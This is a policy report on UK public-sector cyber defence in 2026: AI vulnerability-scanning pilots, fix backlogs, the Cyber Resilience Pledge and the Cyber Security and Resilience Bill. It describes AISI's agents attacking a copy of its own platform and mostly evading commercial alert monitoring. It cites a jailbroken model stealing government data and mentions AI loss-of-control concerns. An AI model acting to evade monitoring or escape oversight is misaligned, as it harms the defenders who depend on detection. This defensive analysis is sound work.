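Stan reports that later in October Narayan told the BBC that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public-sector systems. He may have been counting only the new flaws among the 1,352, which would make them about 37% of the total. That would fit the June case study, since departments already knew about some of the first pilot's findings. But the 500 could also come from separate work or an earlier count. The government doesn't seem to have publicly explained how the two figures relate, so adding them together would be a mistake.

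Ministers presented the total as a success for AI. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) treated it as a reason for serious concern about government systems. Both can be right, since a large number of findings may come from bad code or from a good search. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without knowing what earlier searches had found in these repositories.

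### What ordinary scanners would have found

The pilots had no published comparison group. The obvious test would have been to run ordinary scanners on all 548 repositories, then run the AI and count the real flaws that only the AI found. One team in the first pilot came close by starting with four ordinary tools, including Gitleaks, which searches code for passwords and keys left in by mistake. But the case study doesn't separate the scanners' findings from those the AI added.

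Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane used two Claude models to examine 349 published codebases from 33 public-sector organisations, and found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft login credential in public view for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of its SharePoint sites, where staff store and share documents.

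Kobie's article appeared on 13 November, a month after Narayan's statement to Parliament. It shows that many of these problems remained, but not that the government had missed them, because it doesn't say whether any of the 349 codebases had been in the pilots. Gitleaks is designed to catch exposed credentials, and the government could have looked for them years ago without AI.

Ordinary scanning can produce results on a similar scale. The security vendor Pixee reports in a blog post, *Jailbroken Claude Stole 150GB from a Government*, that the government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans 6,000 public-sector websites and resolves about 400 vulnerabilities a month. The first pilot found about as many in a month. The two services look for different things, and a flaw in a program's logic may be worse than a badly configured website. But the monitoring service's figure is for resolved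 flaws, which is a better measure of security than the number found. The service also cut the time to fix one type of problem from 50 days to eight. That problem affects the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses.

AI's clearest advantage is probably its ability to make connections. In the first pilot, models traced weaknesses from one service into another and linked what the code did to the service's purpose. If this is the main benefit, departments should first run cheap scanners everywhere, then use AI to look for the flaws they miss.

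Some organisations have hidden their public code because it is easy to search. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that the NHS closed its open repositories after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Willison considers this a bad decision. Hiding the code makes an attacker's search harder, but it also keeps out people like Nesbitt-Smith, and any copies attackers have already made will still contain the flaws.

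### AISI attacks its own platform

Searching code is only part of defending a network. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week attempt to break into a copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but contained no real data. Each attack began with an ordinary researcher's access, and the goal was to reach other people's files or steal their login details.

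The staff tried three methods:

- They gave a coding agent the platform's code and told it to act as a security reviewer.
- They let an agent attack the running copy by itself.
- A security researcher worked with an agent and approved each action before it took place.

The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most human time. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model had reported, or impossible to exploit, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them. In June the NCSC's Paul Chichester said that AI was "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" in government, as Expert Insights reported. AISI's experience suggests that this is truer of starting a search for flaws than of judging the results.

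The other two methods found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other researchers' work. A routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI fixed the problem. The route is better evidence than the count of 1,352 because the agents proved that it worked by using it.

AISI also found that a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. Neither result shows how well an AI defender would have done. Narayan told Parliament that the government pilots also helped organisations "detect advanced cyber threats", but he gave no figures for detection.

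### Why finding is not fixing

According to the June case study, "finding isn't the same as fixing". A small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how large the difference can be.

Suppose a department's security team has 60 hours a week to deal with flaws in the department's code. The team takes half an hour to check a report and four hours to fix and test a real flaw. Six in ten reports are real. Ordinary scanners produce 20 reports a week, so the team spends ten hours checking them and 48 hours fixing and testing the 12 real flaws, which leaves two hours to spare.

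Then the department adds an AI scanner, and the team gets 80 reports a week, of which 48 are real. Checking them now takes 40 hours, which leaves time for only five fixes a week, fewer than before. After 13 weeks, the team has a backlog of 559 real flaws.

| Arrangement | Real flaws found a week | Fixes a week | Backlog after a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scanners | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| AI scanner | 48 | 5 | 559 |
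| AI scanner, with AI removing every false report | 48 | 9 | 507 |
| AI scanner, with AI drafting fixes that take people an hour each to test | 48 | 20 | 364 |
| AI scanner, with both kinds of help | 48 | 36 | 156 |

Even filtering out every false report makes little difference, because most of the work is repairs. Drafting the fixes helps more, but the team still falls behind in every case with an AI scanner, and it now has a long list of its own weaknesses that it must keep secret.

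If two of the 48 real flaws each week were critical, the team could still fix those first and have time for three others. At the end of the quarter, it could truthfully say it had fixed every critical flaw. The government's statement about its pilots is likewise true whether departments have a short backlog or a very long one.

In practice, new reports would slow down, since old code contains a limited number of flaws that a given model can find. If the department stopped searching after a quarter and no new reports came in, the team would clear the 559 flaws in about 37 weeks. The danger is greatest during those months, when an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws.

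Real searches have followed this pattern. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The reduction shows how much work is needed before a report is useful to maintainers, though it isn't a false-alarm rate, because several findings can describe the same flaw. In *An AI bug hunt leaves months of work for the security team*, Friesen (2026) draws a similar lesson from Microsoft's research on Linux.

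In May guidance on questions to ask before using AI to look for vulnerabilities, the NCSC had warned that finding flaws could make an organisation less secure if it had no process for managing and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The NCSC advised starting with internet-facing systems and having both AI and people check the results. It also told organisations to find out where a hosted model runs, how long its supplier keeps their data and what permissions the model needs.

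That guidance gives a good reason not to judge a search by the number of flaws it finds. In 2025 more than 40,000 flaws were added to the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The American agency CISA recorded about 400 as newly exploited that year, about 1% of the number of new entries, and only about 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them. The true numbers of exploited flaws are higher, because nobody sees every attack, and AI may raise the proportion by making flaws easier to exploit. Still, fixing ten flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit could do more good than fixing 500 chosen at random.

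### The patch wave

Besides their own code, most organisations run a lot of software that they didn't write, and AI is increasing the number of updates they have to install. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse warned of this "patch wave" on 1 May, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

Software makers have spent decades putting off repairs and building new features on top of old code, leaving a backlog of work that programmers call "technical debt". Whitehouse expected AI to cause a "forced correction", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Makers with early access to models such as Mythos Preview would find many old flaws at once and release fixes. Each customer would then have to install those fixes before attackers could use them to learn about the flaws.

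For a hospital trust, the wave of software fixes means many more nights of restarting servers and checking that everything still works. The trust didn't choose to look for these flaws and can't slow the search down. A software maker that finds a flaw before any attacker does and fixes it within a day can still put the trust in more danger for the next month.

Early signs suggest Whitehouse was right. By late July, researchers were on course to find about twice as many flaws in popular products in 2026 as in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026). In the autumn, PHP2Shell required emergency updates, and the Linux project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. It isn't yet clear whether the rate will fall once makers have fixed their old code. It could stay high because AI also helps people write new software faster, which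 brings new flaws.

### AI that writes the repair

If AI could also write the fixes, software makers at least might keep up. The best-known public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of those, or about 80%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11.

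These are combined totals, so any single system did worse. But the contest is more than a year old and today's models are much better, so the combined figure for similar problems would probably be above 80% now.

The contest is weaker evidence about repairs to live systems, because its software had tests that could show whether a patch had removed the flaw without breaking the program. Old government systems often have few such tests, and sometimes nobody is left who knows what the program is supposed to do. A patch can also pass every test and still fail in use, for example if it changes undocumented behaviour that a hospital depends on. Such a failure could do the same kind of harm as an agent wrongly blocking a connection.

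The contest also did not measure whether patches could be installed promptly. Even a perfect patch for the water company's remote-access software would have to wait for a planned shutdown. This suggests that automated repair will first help the big software makers and cloud companies, because they own their code, test it thoroughly and can update millions of customers at once. Water companies and hospitals, which Cyber Shield is mainly supposed to protect, will probably benefit later.

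### One more tool, or a lasting advantage?

People who accept these results still disagree about their long-term implications. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan published in May, treats AI as the latest in a series of tools that both attackers and defenders adopt. In the 2000s, many people worried that free programs such as Metasploit, which packages known attacks for reuse, would let anybody become a hacker. Attackers did adopt these programs, but defenders also used them to test their own networks. Human skill still mattered, though more of the work was automated.

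Tuncdogan expects the same to happen again. AI will expose some organisations before they can respond, and then defenders will catch up. The contest will move to whatever AI can't yet do, such as recruiting an insider or attacking physical equipment. On this view, Britain needs to adopt the tools quickly to avoid falling behind, but shouldn't expect a lasting advantage from them.

The comparison with Metasploit is helpful but imperfect, because Metasploit mostly made known attacks easier to use, while the newest models find unknown flaws and invent ways to exploit them. People may also have nothing useful left to contribute if AI improves at the remaining tasks as quickly as it has at AISI's simulated attacks.

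Defenders could gain a lasting advantage from AI if the flaws in a given program can run out. Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox web browser. Once Firefox's makers have fixed them, nobody can use them against an updated browser. If makers also search new code before releasing it, attackers with the same model should find very little. According to earlier research by the think tank RAND, cited in the RUSI commentary, an exploit for a secret flaw remained useful for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. Regular AI searches could make that time much shorter and ruin the stockpiles of exploits that intelligence services have built up at great expense.

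Attackers could gain a lasting advantage because, as Chismon argued, they don't have to wait for anyone's permission, while defenders have to test and install every repair. Attackers may not be far behind in technology either. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of GCHQ, said researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The directorate concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume they had many months before attackers caught up.

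AI may help defenders in some places and attackers in others. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers within days, so its users could become considerably safer. A factory controller that nobody has updated since 2012 will only become easier to attack. AI could widen the gap between well-run and badly run networks, and a national average would not show this.

### What to measure

Chapman reports that the government is spending another £24 million to extend AI hardening to more systems, though this may be the same £24 million that the October package listed for cyber security in public services. Departments can't all go first, so ministers could collect better evidence by choosing the order by lot. Six months later, independent testers could try to break into the hardened systems and similar ones still waiting. If they got into both groups equally often, the thousands of findings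 would not have made much difference.

Four other measurements would help to decide between the opposing views:

| What to measure | Defenders are gaining if | Attackers are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws that the latest model finds in code that an earlier model searched and people then fixed | The number falls towards zero | It stays high |
| Time from the release of a patch to its installation, compared with the time to the first attack | Most organisations install it first | Most attacks come first |
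| Who first knew of the flaws that attackers used | Makers knew of most of them and had released patches | Attackers found most of them first |
| How long a secret flaw remains useful to an attacker | Much less than the old average of 6.9 years | About as long as before, or longer |

If Tuncdogan is right, the second and third measures should get worse for a year or two and then return to roughly their earlier levels. While they are getting worse, this will be hard to distinguish from a real gain for attackers, so it is important to start recording the figures now. Results should also be reported separately for software makers, large organisations and those with a lot of old equipment, because they may differ.

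In late November an attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and officials took some systems offline as a precaution. There were signs that the attackers may have used AI, Chapman reports, and Burnham ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. The attack came after the pilots, but nobody can tell from one incident whether the pilots had prevented others. The review could more usefully establish whether the attackers got in through a flaw that the department already knew about but had not fixed.

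## The Cyber Resilience Pledge and the case for law

Most British companies will never run a blue agent. In April, Jarvis offered them the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary promise to take three fairly ordinary security measures. More than 140 organisations had signed it by mid-September. Parliament is in the last stages of passing a law that would require operators of essential services to protect their networks, but the law would not cover most of the businesses that ministers want to sign the Pledge.

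### What a company promises

To join, a company's chair or chief executive signs a standard declaration and returns it to the government. The company then has to meet a series of deadlines listed in the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026).

| Time after signing | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 1 month | Register for Early Warning |
| 2 months | Put the signed declaration on its website, and register for the Supplier Check Tool, which shows which suppliers hold Cyber Essentials |
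| 3 months | Have every board member take the NCSC's training on governing cyber risk, and repeat it every year |
| 12 months | Publish an update on its progress |
| No deadline | Carry out everything in the Cyber Governance Code of Practice; audit Cyber Essentials coverage across its whole supply chain and discuss the results at a board meeting; decide which suppliers must have the certificate |

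Only the quick jobs have deadlines. Registering for Early Warning, for example, takes about five minutes. A hotel chain would give the NCSC its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC would warn the chain if one of its machines seemed to be in contact with a known criminal server. The warning is useful only if somebody there reads it and knows which machine it refers to.

Implementing the Code is much more work. The Code covers decisions directors should take themselves, such as how much cyber risk the company will accept and how it would keep operating during an attack. Many boards leave these decisions to the IT department, which may not have the authority to stop a risky project or pay to replace an old system.

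The government has "no formal assurance mechanism" for the Pledge. Officials can check whether a company has registered for Early Warning and the Supplier Check Tool, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its board had seriously discussed an audit. Under the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026), a company that can't complete an action promises to tell the government why. It may then withdraw, or officials may remove it from the list. It faces no fine, and the government has not promised to announce removals.

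### Did ministers soften the third action?

The three actions in the April 2026 Pledge come from a letter, the UK government's *Making cyber security a board responsibility* (2025). Four ministers, including Jarvis, sent it to the heads of leading companies on 13 October 2025, and Horne and the head of the National Crime Agency co-signed it. They pointed out that the government already required most of its own suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials standards, and asked companies to "embed the same requirements across your own supply chain".

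By 22 April the terms had changed, although their heading still included the word "require". A signatory now promises to take "a risk-based approach" to requiring the certificate. Its board can exempt a supplier if the exemption fits the company's attitude to risk and the company gets adequate assurance another way.

Successive versions of the web page for the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) show that officials updated the links and the details of the launch but did not change the three actions. The wording was still the same in October, after the culture department had taken over the pledge. The audit and the Supplier Check Tool were already in the April text, although some reports of the July launch mentioned them in a way that could suggest ministers had retreated since then.

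The confusion probably comes from shortened descriptions of the third action. On 12 May, in the UK government's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*, ministers described it simply as requiring certification across supply chains. DSIT (2026) described it in much the same way in a newsletter nine days later.

Suppose a supermarket with 2,000 suppliers signs the Pledge. It audits them and finds that 200 hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. The board decides to require the certificate from another 50 that can connect to the supermarket's network, and to accept a questionnaire from each of the remaining 1,750. If the board honestly thinks that is adequate, the supermarket has kept its promise, although seven in eight suppliers still have no certificate.

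This flexibility is reasonable up to a point, because a payroll company that holds every employee's bank details is a much greater risk than a florist that delivers to head office. Making both get the same certificate would waste the florist's time. But the supermarket judges its own decision and doesn't have to publish the audit.

In the October letter, ministers also told companies to put the Cyber Essentials controls in place on their own systems. They dropped this request from the Pledge entirely. The government still encourages companies to adopt the controls, but a company can sign the Pledge and demand certificates from its suppliers without getting one itself.

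In October ministers only encouraged directors to take the training and "strongly" advised companies to register for Early Warning. The Pledge turns these first two actions into commitments with deadlines.

### Who has signed

By April, Baroness Lloyd had invited the leaders of more than 180 large businesses to sign the pledge. Just over 60 organisations had signed by the launch at 10 Downing Street on 7 July, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S among first businesses to sign UK government's resilience pledge*, so at most about a third of the invited businesses had signed by then. On 15 September, DCMS (2026), the enlarged culture department, gave the latest official total of "over 140".

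The first signatories included Marks and Spencer, the building society Nationwide, the broadcaster ITV, Vodafone, Accenture, Deloitte, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare. Tesco, Harrods, the hotel owner Whitbread, Harbour Energy and the company that runs Bristol's port joined during the summer. Customers would notice if businesses like these failed, and several of them have thousands of suppliers.

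They are not typical of the later signatories, though. By 21 August, officials had added 67 more names to the list of signatories to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). Judging by the names, most are IT or cyber security companies, and many look like small consultancies. The Pledge is open to organisations of any size, but a company that helps others get Cyber Essentials has an obvious commercial reason to support a promise to demand it. The rise from 60 to 140 therefore overstates how far the Pledge has spread among large companies outside the technology industry.

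None of the companies in the launch coverage or the summer additions is a frontier AI lab. Microsoft comes closest, because it builds AI models as well as selling software. The labs' absence is weak evidence of their view of Cyber Shield, since the Pledge concerns a company's own governance and suppliers. But hospitals that an AI company's model helps defend will want to know how well the company protects itself, and signing would be an easy first step towards showing them.

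The government had more influence over its 39 strategic suppliers, the companies it relies on to deliver important services. It has been preparing a Government Cyber Charter with them and invited all of them to sign the Pledge as a first commitment. IT Pro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* reported that only a little more than half had signed by the launch. Serco, a large government contractor, joined the list two weeks later, so some of the others may only have been slow. Still, nearly half had not signed by the launch, even though the Pledge was free and unenforceable and a very large customer had asked them to sign it.

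### What a Cyber Essentials certificate is worth

The third action could affect far more organisations than the other two, so the value of the Pledge depends heavily on whether Cyber Essentials works. The certificate covers five controls:

- firewalls, which block connections from the internet that nobody needs;
- secure configuration, which includes changing default passwords and removing unused accounts;
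- security updates, which the company must install within 14 days if they fix a serious flaw;
- access control, which gives staff only the access they need and requires a second proof of identity for cloud services;
- malware protection, which stops known malicious programs, or any program the company hasn't approved, from running.

These controls are meant to stop common, untargeted attacks. They would do little against a zero-day, or against a caller who persuades a help desk to reset somebody's password. Marks and Spencer says its attackers got in by impersonating someone, so it could have required certificates from all its suppliers and still suffered the attack.

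The NCSC's findings in the autumn make the controls look more useful, because the people using AI agents to break into British organisations were exploiting familiar weaknesses. But the rules let a certified company leave a known flaw open for up to 14 days, which now looks slow because the NCSC advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

The government's preferred evidence is the 92% difference in insurance claims. Ministers cited it in the October letter without giving a source or explaining how it was calculated. Much of the difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to get certified.

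Certified companies could make 92% fewer claims whether the certificate prevents many claims or none. Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 in every 1,000 uncertified companies make a claim each year, compared with 2 in every 1,000 certified ones, which is 92% fewer. If the certified companies would have made 25 claims without the certificate, it prevented 23. If they were already careful and would have made only 8, it prevented 6. If they would have made 2 anyway, it prevented none.

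Insurance might distort the comparison in another way. Small British companies that certify their whole organisation can get a limited cyber policy with the certificate, and an owner who wasn't looking for insurance may forget to claim. Any effect on the 92% depends on which policies the calculation included.

The information pack's second figure is that some organisations have seen "up to an 80% reduction in incidents" after making the certificate compulsory for third parties. The pack links to an account of St James's Place, a wealth management company that required its partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. This is better evidence in one respect, because the partners didn't choose to be certified, so the result can't simply reflect how careful they were. But "up to" suggests that 80% was the best result. Cyber Essentials Plus is also stricter than the basic certificate, because an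 assessor tests the company's machines instead of only reviewing a questionnaire. And St James's Place has much more control over its partners than a supermarket has over a software supplier.

The controls include changing default passwords and installing updates, which almost certainly prevents some attacks, but it is much less certain how many. Companies that volunteer for the certificate are usually careful already, so the Pledge could help to answer this by adding suppliers that get certified only because a signatory demands it. The government could compare these suppliers' incidents with those of similar suppliers whose customers didn't require the certificate.

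The scheme has plenty of room to grow. DCMS counted 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to 30 June, including 15,185 for Plus. A company has to pass the basic level before it can get Plus, so the number of certified organisations is probably nearer 46,000. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so the certified share would be a little over 3%, or less after excluding charities and public bodies. The share is under 1% if sole traders and other businesses without staff are included in the total.

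The annual total was 2,340 (about 4%) higher than three months earlier. Most signatories joined after the period these figures cover, so the figures are a useful baseline for the Pledge but can't show that it has worked.

### Why start with a promise?

The best reason to use a pledge rather than a law is speed. Ministers wrote to companies in October 2025, published the Pledge six months later and launched it less than three months after that. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by comparison, has been in development for more than five years. Legislation has been slow in the EU too. Member states had until October 2024 to put the NIS2 cyber security directive into national law, but in July 2026 the European Commission was still taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for not having done so, according to Osborne Clarke.

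A pledge is also cheap to run because it doesn't need inspectors, and the government can revise the three actions at the end of each 12-month cycle. That flexibility is valuable when AI is changing attacks this quickly. A law that fixed today's 14-day rule for updates might soon do harm by making companies think two weeks was good enough.

A company that signs is under pressure to keep its promises because its reputation is at stake. Its name is on a government website, its customers can read its declaration, and a year later it has to say publicly what it has done. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald has put the standard text on its own site as Mott MacDonald's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*. If attackers later got into a signatory's systems because it had ignored its promises, journalists and shareholders could cite the pledge when criticising the board.

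The strongest argument, though, is that a few large customers can reach many small firms. Suppose 30 of the signatories have 2,000 British suppliers each, with no overlap. Requiring Cyber Essentials from all of them would reach 60,000 companies, more than hold the certificate today, while requiring it from only the riskiest 5% would reach 3,000. The "risk-based" wording could therefore make a twentyfold difference to how many companies the same signatories reach.

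Many large companies would have to change what they do to keep even the weaker promise. In this year's government survey, only 48% of large businesses said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The others would at least learn about those risks from an audit.

### Companies that don't sign

The case for law starts from the fact that the companies that volunteer are mostly those already careful about cyber security. A business whose board has never discussed the subject is unlikely to volunteer for government checks on whether it has. The pledge's signatories include security consultancies, which are among the companies that least need persuading.

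Even a company that understands its own interests may spend too little on cyber security, because it doesn't bear all the costs of an attack. The UK government's information pack puts the average cost of a significant attack to a business at almost £195,000, and a sensible board will spend something to avoid that. But the attack on Jaguar Land Rover also hurt thousands of other organisations, and a board weighing only its own losses would have ignored theirs. A fine can make a board consider those losses, rather than relying on its conscience as a pledge does.

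Ministers accept this argument for ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment. Just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported attacks in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), and the government thinks significant cases go unreported. On 3 December it said it would make reporting compulsory for medium and large businesses. It also plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, so that criminals have less reason to attack them.

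These rules would go into the National Security Bill, which is separate from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would apply to ordinary large companies, including retailers and carmakers, but only after a ransomware attack. The government hasn't proposed to make the Pledge's preventive measures compulsory for those companies.

### What the Bill would require

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 regulations that cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. It would extend them to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Regulators would be able to designate a supplier as critical if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

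These organisations would have to take proportionate steps to protect their systems. Secondary legislation would later set out the detailed requirements. It would be designed to be consistent with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which is far more demanding than Cyber Essentials.

The Bill would also tighten the rules on reporting. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that an organisation would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident, and a full report within 72 hours. Both would go to the NCSC as well as the regulator. Organisations would have to report a significant break-in even if nothing had stopped working yet, which could help the NCSC find the quiet "prepositioning" that worries Horne.

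Data centres, managed service providers and certain digital services would also have to tell affected customers. If a company that runs a hospital trust's IT discovered an intruder at 9am on Monday, it would have until 9am on Tuesday to notify the authorities and until 9am on Thursday to file the full report. Its legal duty to tell the hospital would begin only after that. In AISI's tests, the fastest model typically took over a protected network in about 15 hours. A supplier could warn the hospital sooner, but the deadlines would allow it to wait until the damage was done.

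When the notice does arrive, the hospital's staff may not believe it, because a message telling people to change their passwords after an attack looks a lot like phishing. In a survey of 1,000 British adults for Exclaimer, a company that sells email tools, 46% said they had questioned whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer sensibly recommends that companies agree with customers in advance how to confirm a warning.

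The Bill differs from the Pledge most in its penalties. In the version ministers introduced in November 2025, the maximum fine for the most serious failures was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A water company with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of up to £40 million. According to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*, peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable. That would go much further than the Pledge, under which board responsibility means taking a course and paying attention to cyber security.

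### Who stays outside

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would not directly cover Marks and Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover, although they suffered two of the most damaging attacks of 2025. Narayan had to write to MPs in July to explain why the food industry was not included, according to the UK Parliament's page on the bill. A minister told Parliament that "we regulate only where we must", in a debate published by Westminster Brief.

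The Bill could protect some of these companies indirectly. An unregulated retailer that pays a managed service provider to run its help desk would have a regulated supplier. But the Bill would not cover the retailer's own old systems or staff.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the Bill a useful baseline with limited scope, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The committee urged ministers to widen cyber regulation and give regulators enough money and staff to enforce it. Many observers had already complained that most of the public sector falls outside the Bill. Government departments have a separate plan, but fines would not be a useful way to enforce it because the government would be fining itself.

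The committee was right to address enforcement alongside scope. If Parliament brought thousands more companies under the Bill without funding more inspectors, regulators would have less time for each water company. The Pledge and the Bill therefore compete less than the debate over voluntary action and law suggests. Compulsion is easier to justify for a water company, whose customers can't switch supplier, than for a chain of gift shops. Large retailers, food companies and manufacturers fall in between and are the difficult cases. Their failures can do a lot of harm, and for now the government relies on them to volunteer.

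### Still not law in early December

The Bill had not become law by 5 December. The Commons passed it on 16 June, but the Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

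Passing the Bill won't bring all its duties into force. Ministers still have to write the secondary legislation and consult on it, and Martin reports that enforcement is not expected until 2028. The NCSC expects attackers to be using AI against ageing infrastructure by that year, so enforcement may begin at about the same time as the attacks the law is meant to prevent.

The government kept adding to the Bill during the year. In August it floated new measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). Such a power might one day affect which AI models are chosen for Cyber Shield, particularly if a hospital wanted to run a Chinese one.

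When it announced its plans for reporting near misses on 12 October, the Cabinet Office also said it would explore changes to the Bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI "loss of control", in which an autonomous system escapes human oversight. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow. The government also proposed to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes.

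So the October changes set a general direction but leave most of the detail for later. The Bill regulates essential services and some of their suppliers, but the lab that made an AI model may have the best information about an incident involving it. If a hospital's blue agent disconnected the wrong server, the hospital could report what happened but might not know why. Regulators could perhaps designate a lab as a critical supplier if enough hospitals depended on its model. Otherwise the hospital would need a contract that required the lab to help.

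Another legal change could matter more to ordinary businesses. Martin reports that in the October Budget the government promised to consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". At present, a company that installs faulty software usually bears most of the loss when criminals exploit it. If the software's maker had to pay more of that loss, it would have a stronger reason to find flaws before selling the product. Its customers would benefit whether or not they had signed a pledge.

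### The missing Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan, which is supposed to connect all this, had not appeared by 5 December either, though Jarvis had promised it for the summer. According to Martin, officials had aimed for mid-November before settling on 9 December. The Cabinet Office said on 3 December that Jarvis would launch the Plan "next week", which fits that date.

So far, the public knows only what ministers and officials have disclosed about the Plan. It will include the ransomware ban and compulsory reporting. The government calls the Pledge a central pillar of the Plan, and Martin understands that the document will have three parts: threat, growth and resilience.

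People familiar with the Plan also expect it to draw on the way Horne divided cyberspace at RUSI in June. His "near space" is each organisation's own network, where the Pledge and the Bill apply. The "far space" is where Britain takes offensive action against its adversaries. The "mid space" between them consists of shared cloud, technology and telecommunications services, mostly privately owned, where the government would work with the providers to disrupt attacks. Cyber Shield would probably operate in the near and mid spaces, since its agents would run inside individual networks and its national blocking would depend on internet providers.

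The delay does harm even if the Plan turns out to be good. Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the Lords committee, told Martin that its continued absence was "not just frustrating, it is serious". Companies deciding whether to sign the Pledge, wait for the Bill or buy an AI product have had to guess what the government will want from them next year. Officials reply that a lot of work has continued behind the scenes, and the October funding supports that claim.

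Martin's sources say the important details will be in the implementation schedule, which should set out when each measure will happen. If the schedule includes Cyber Shield, the programme will have its first official timetable.
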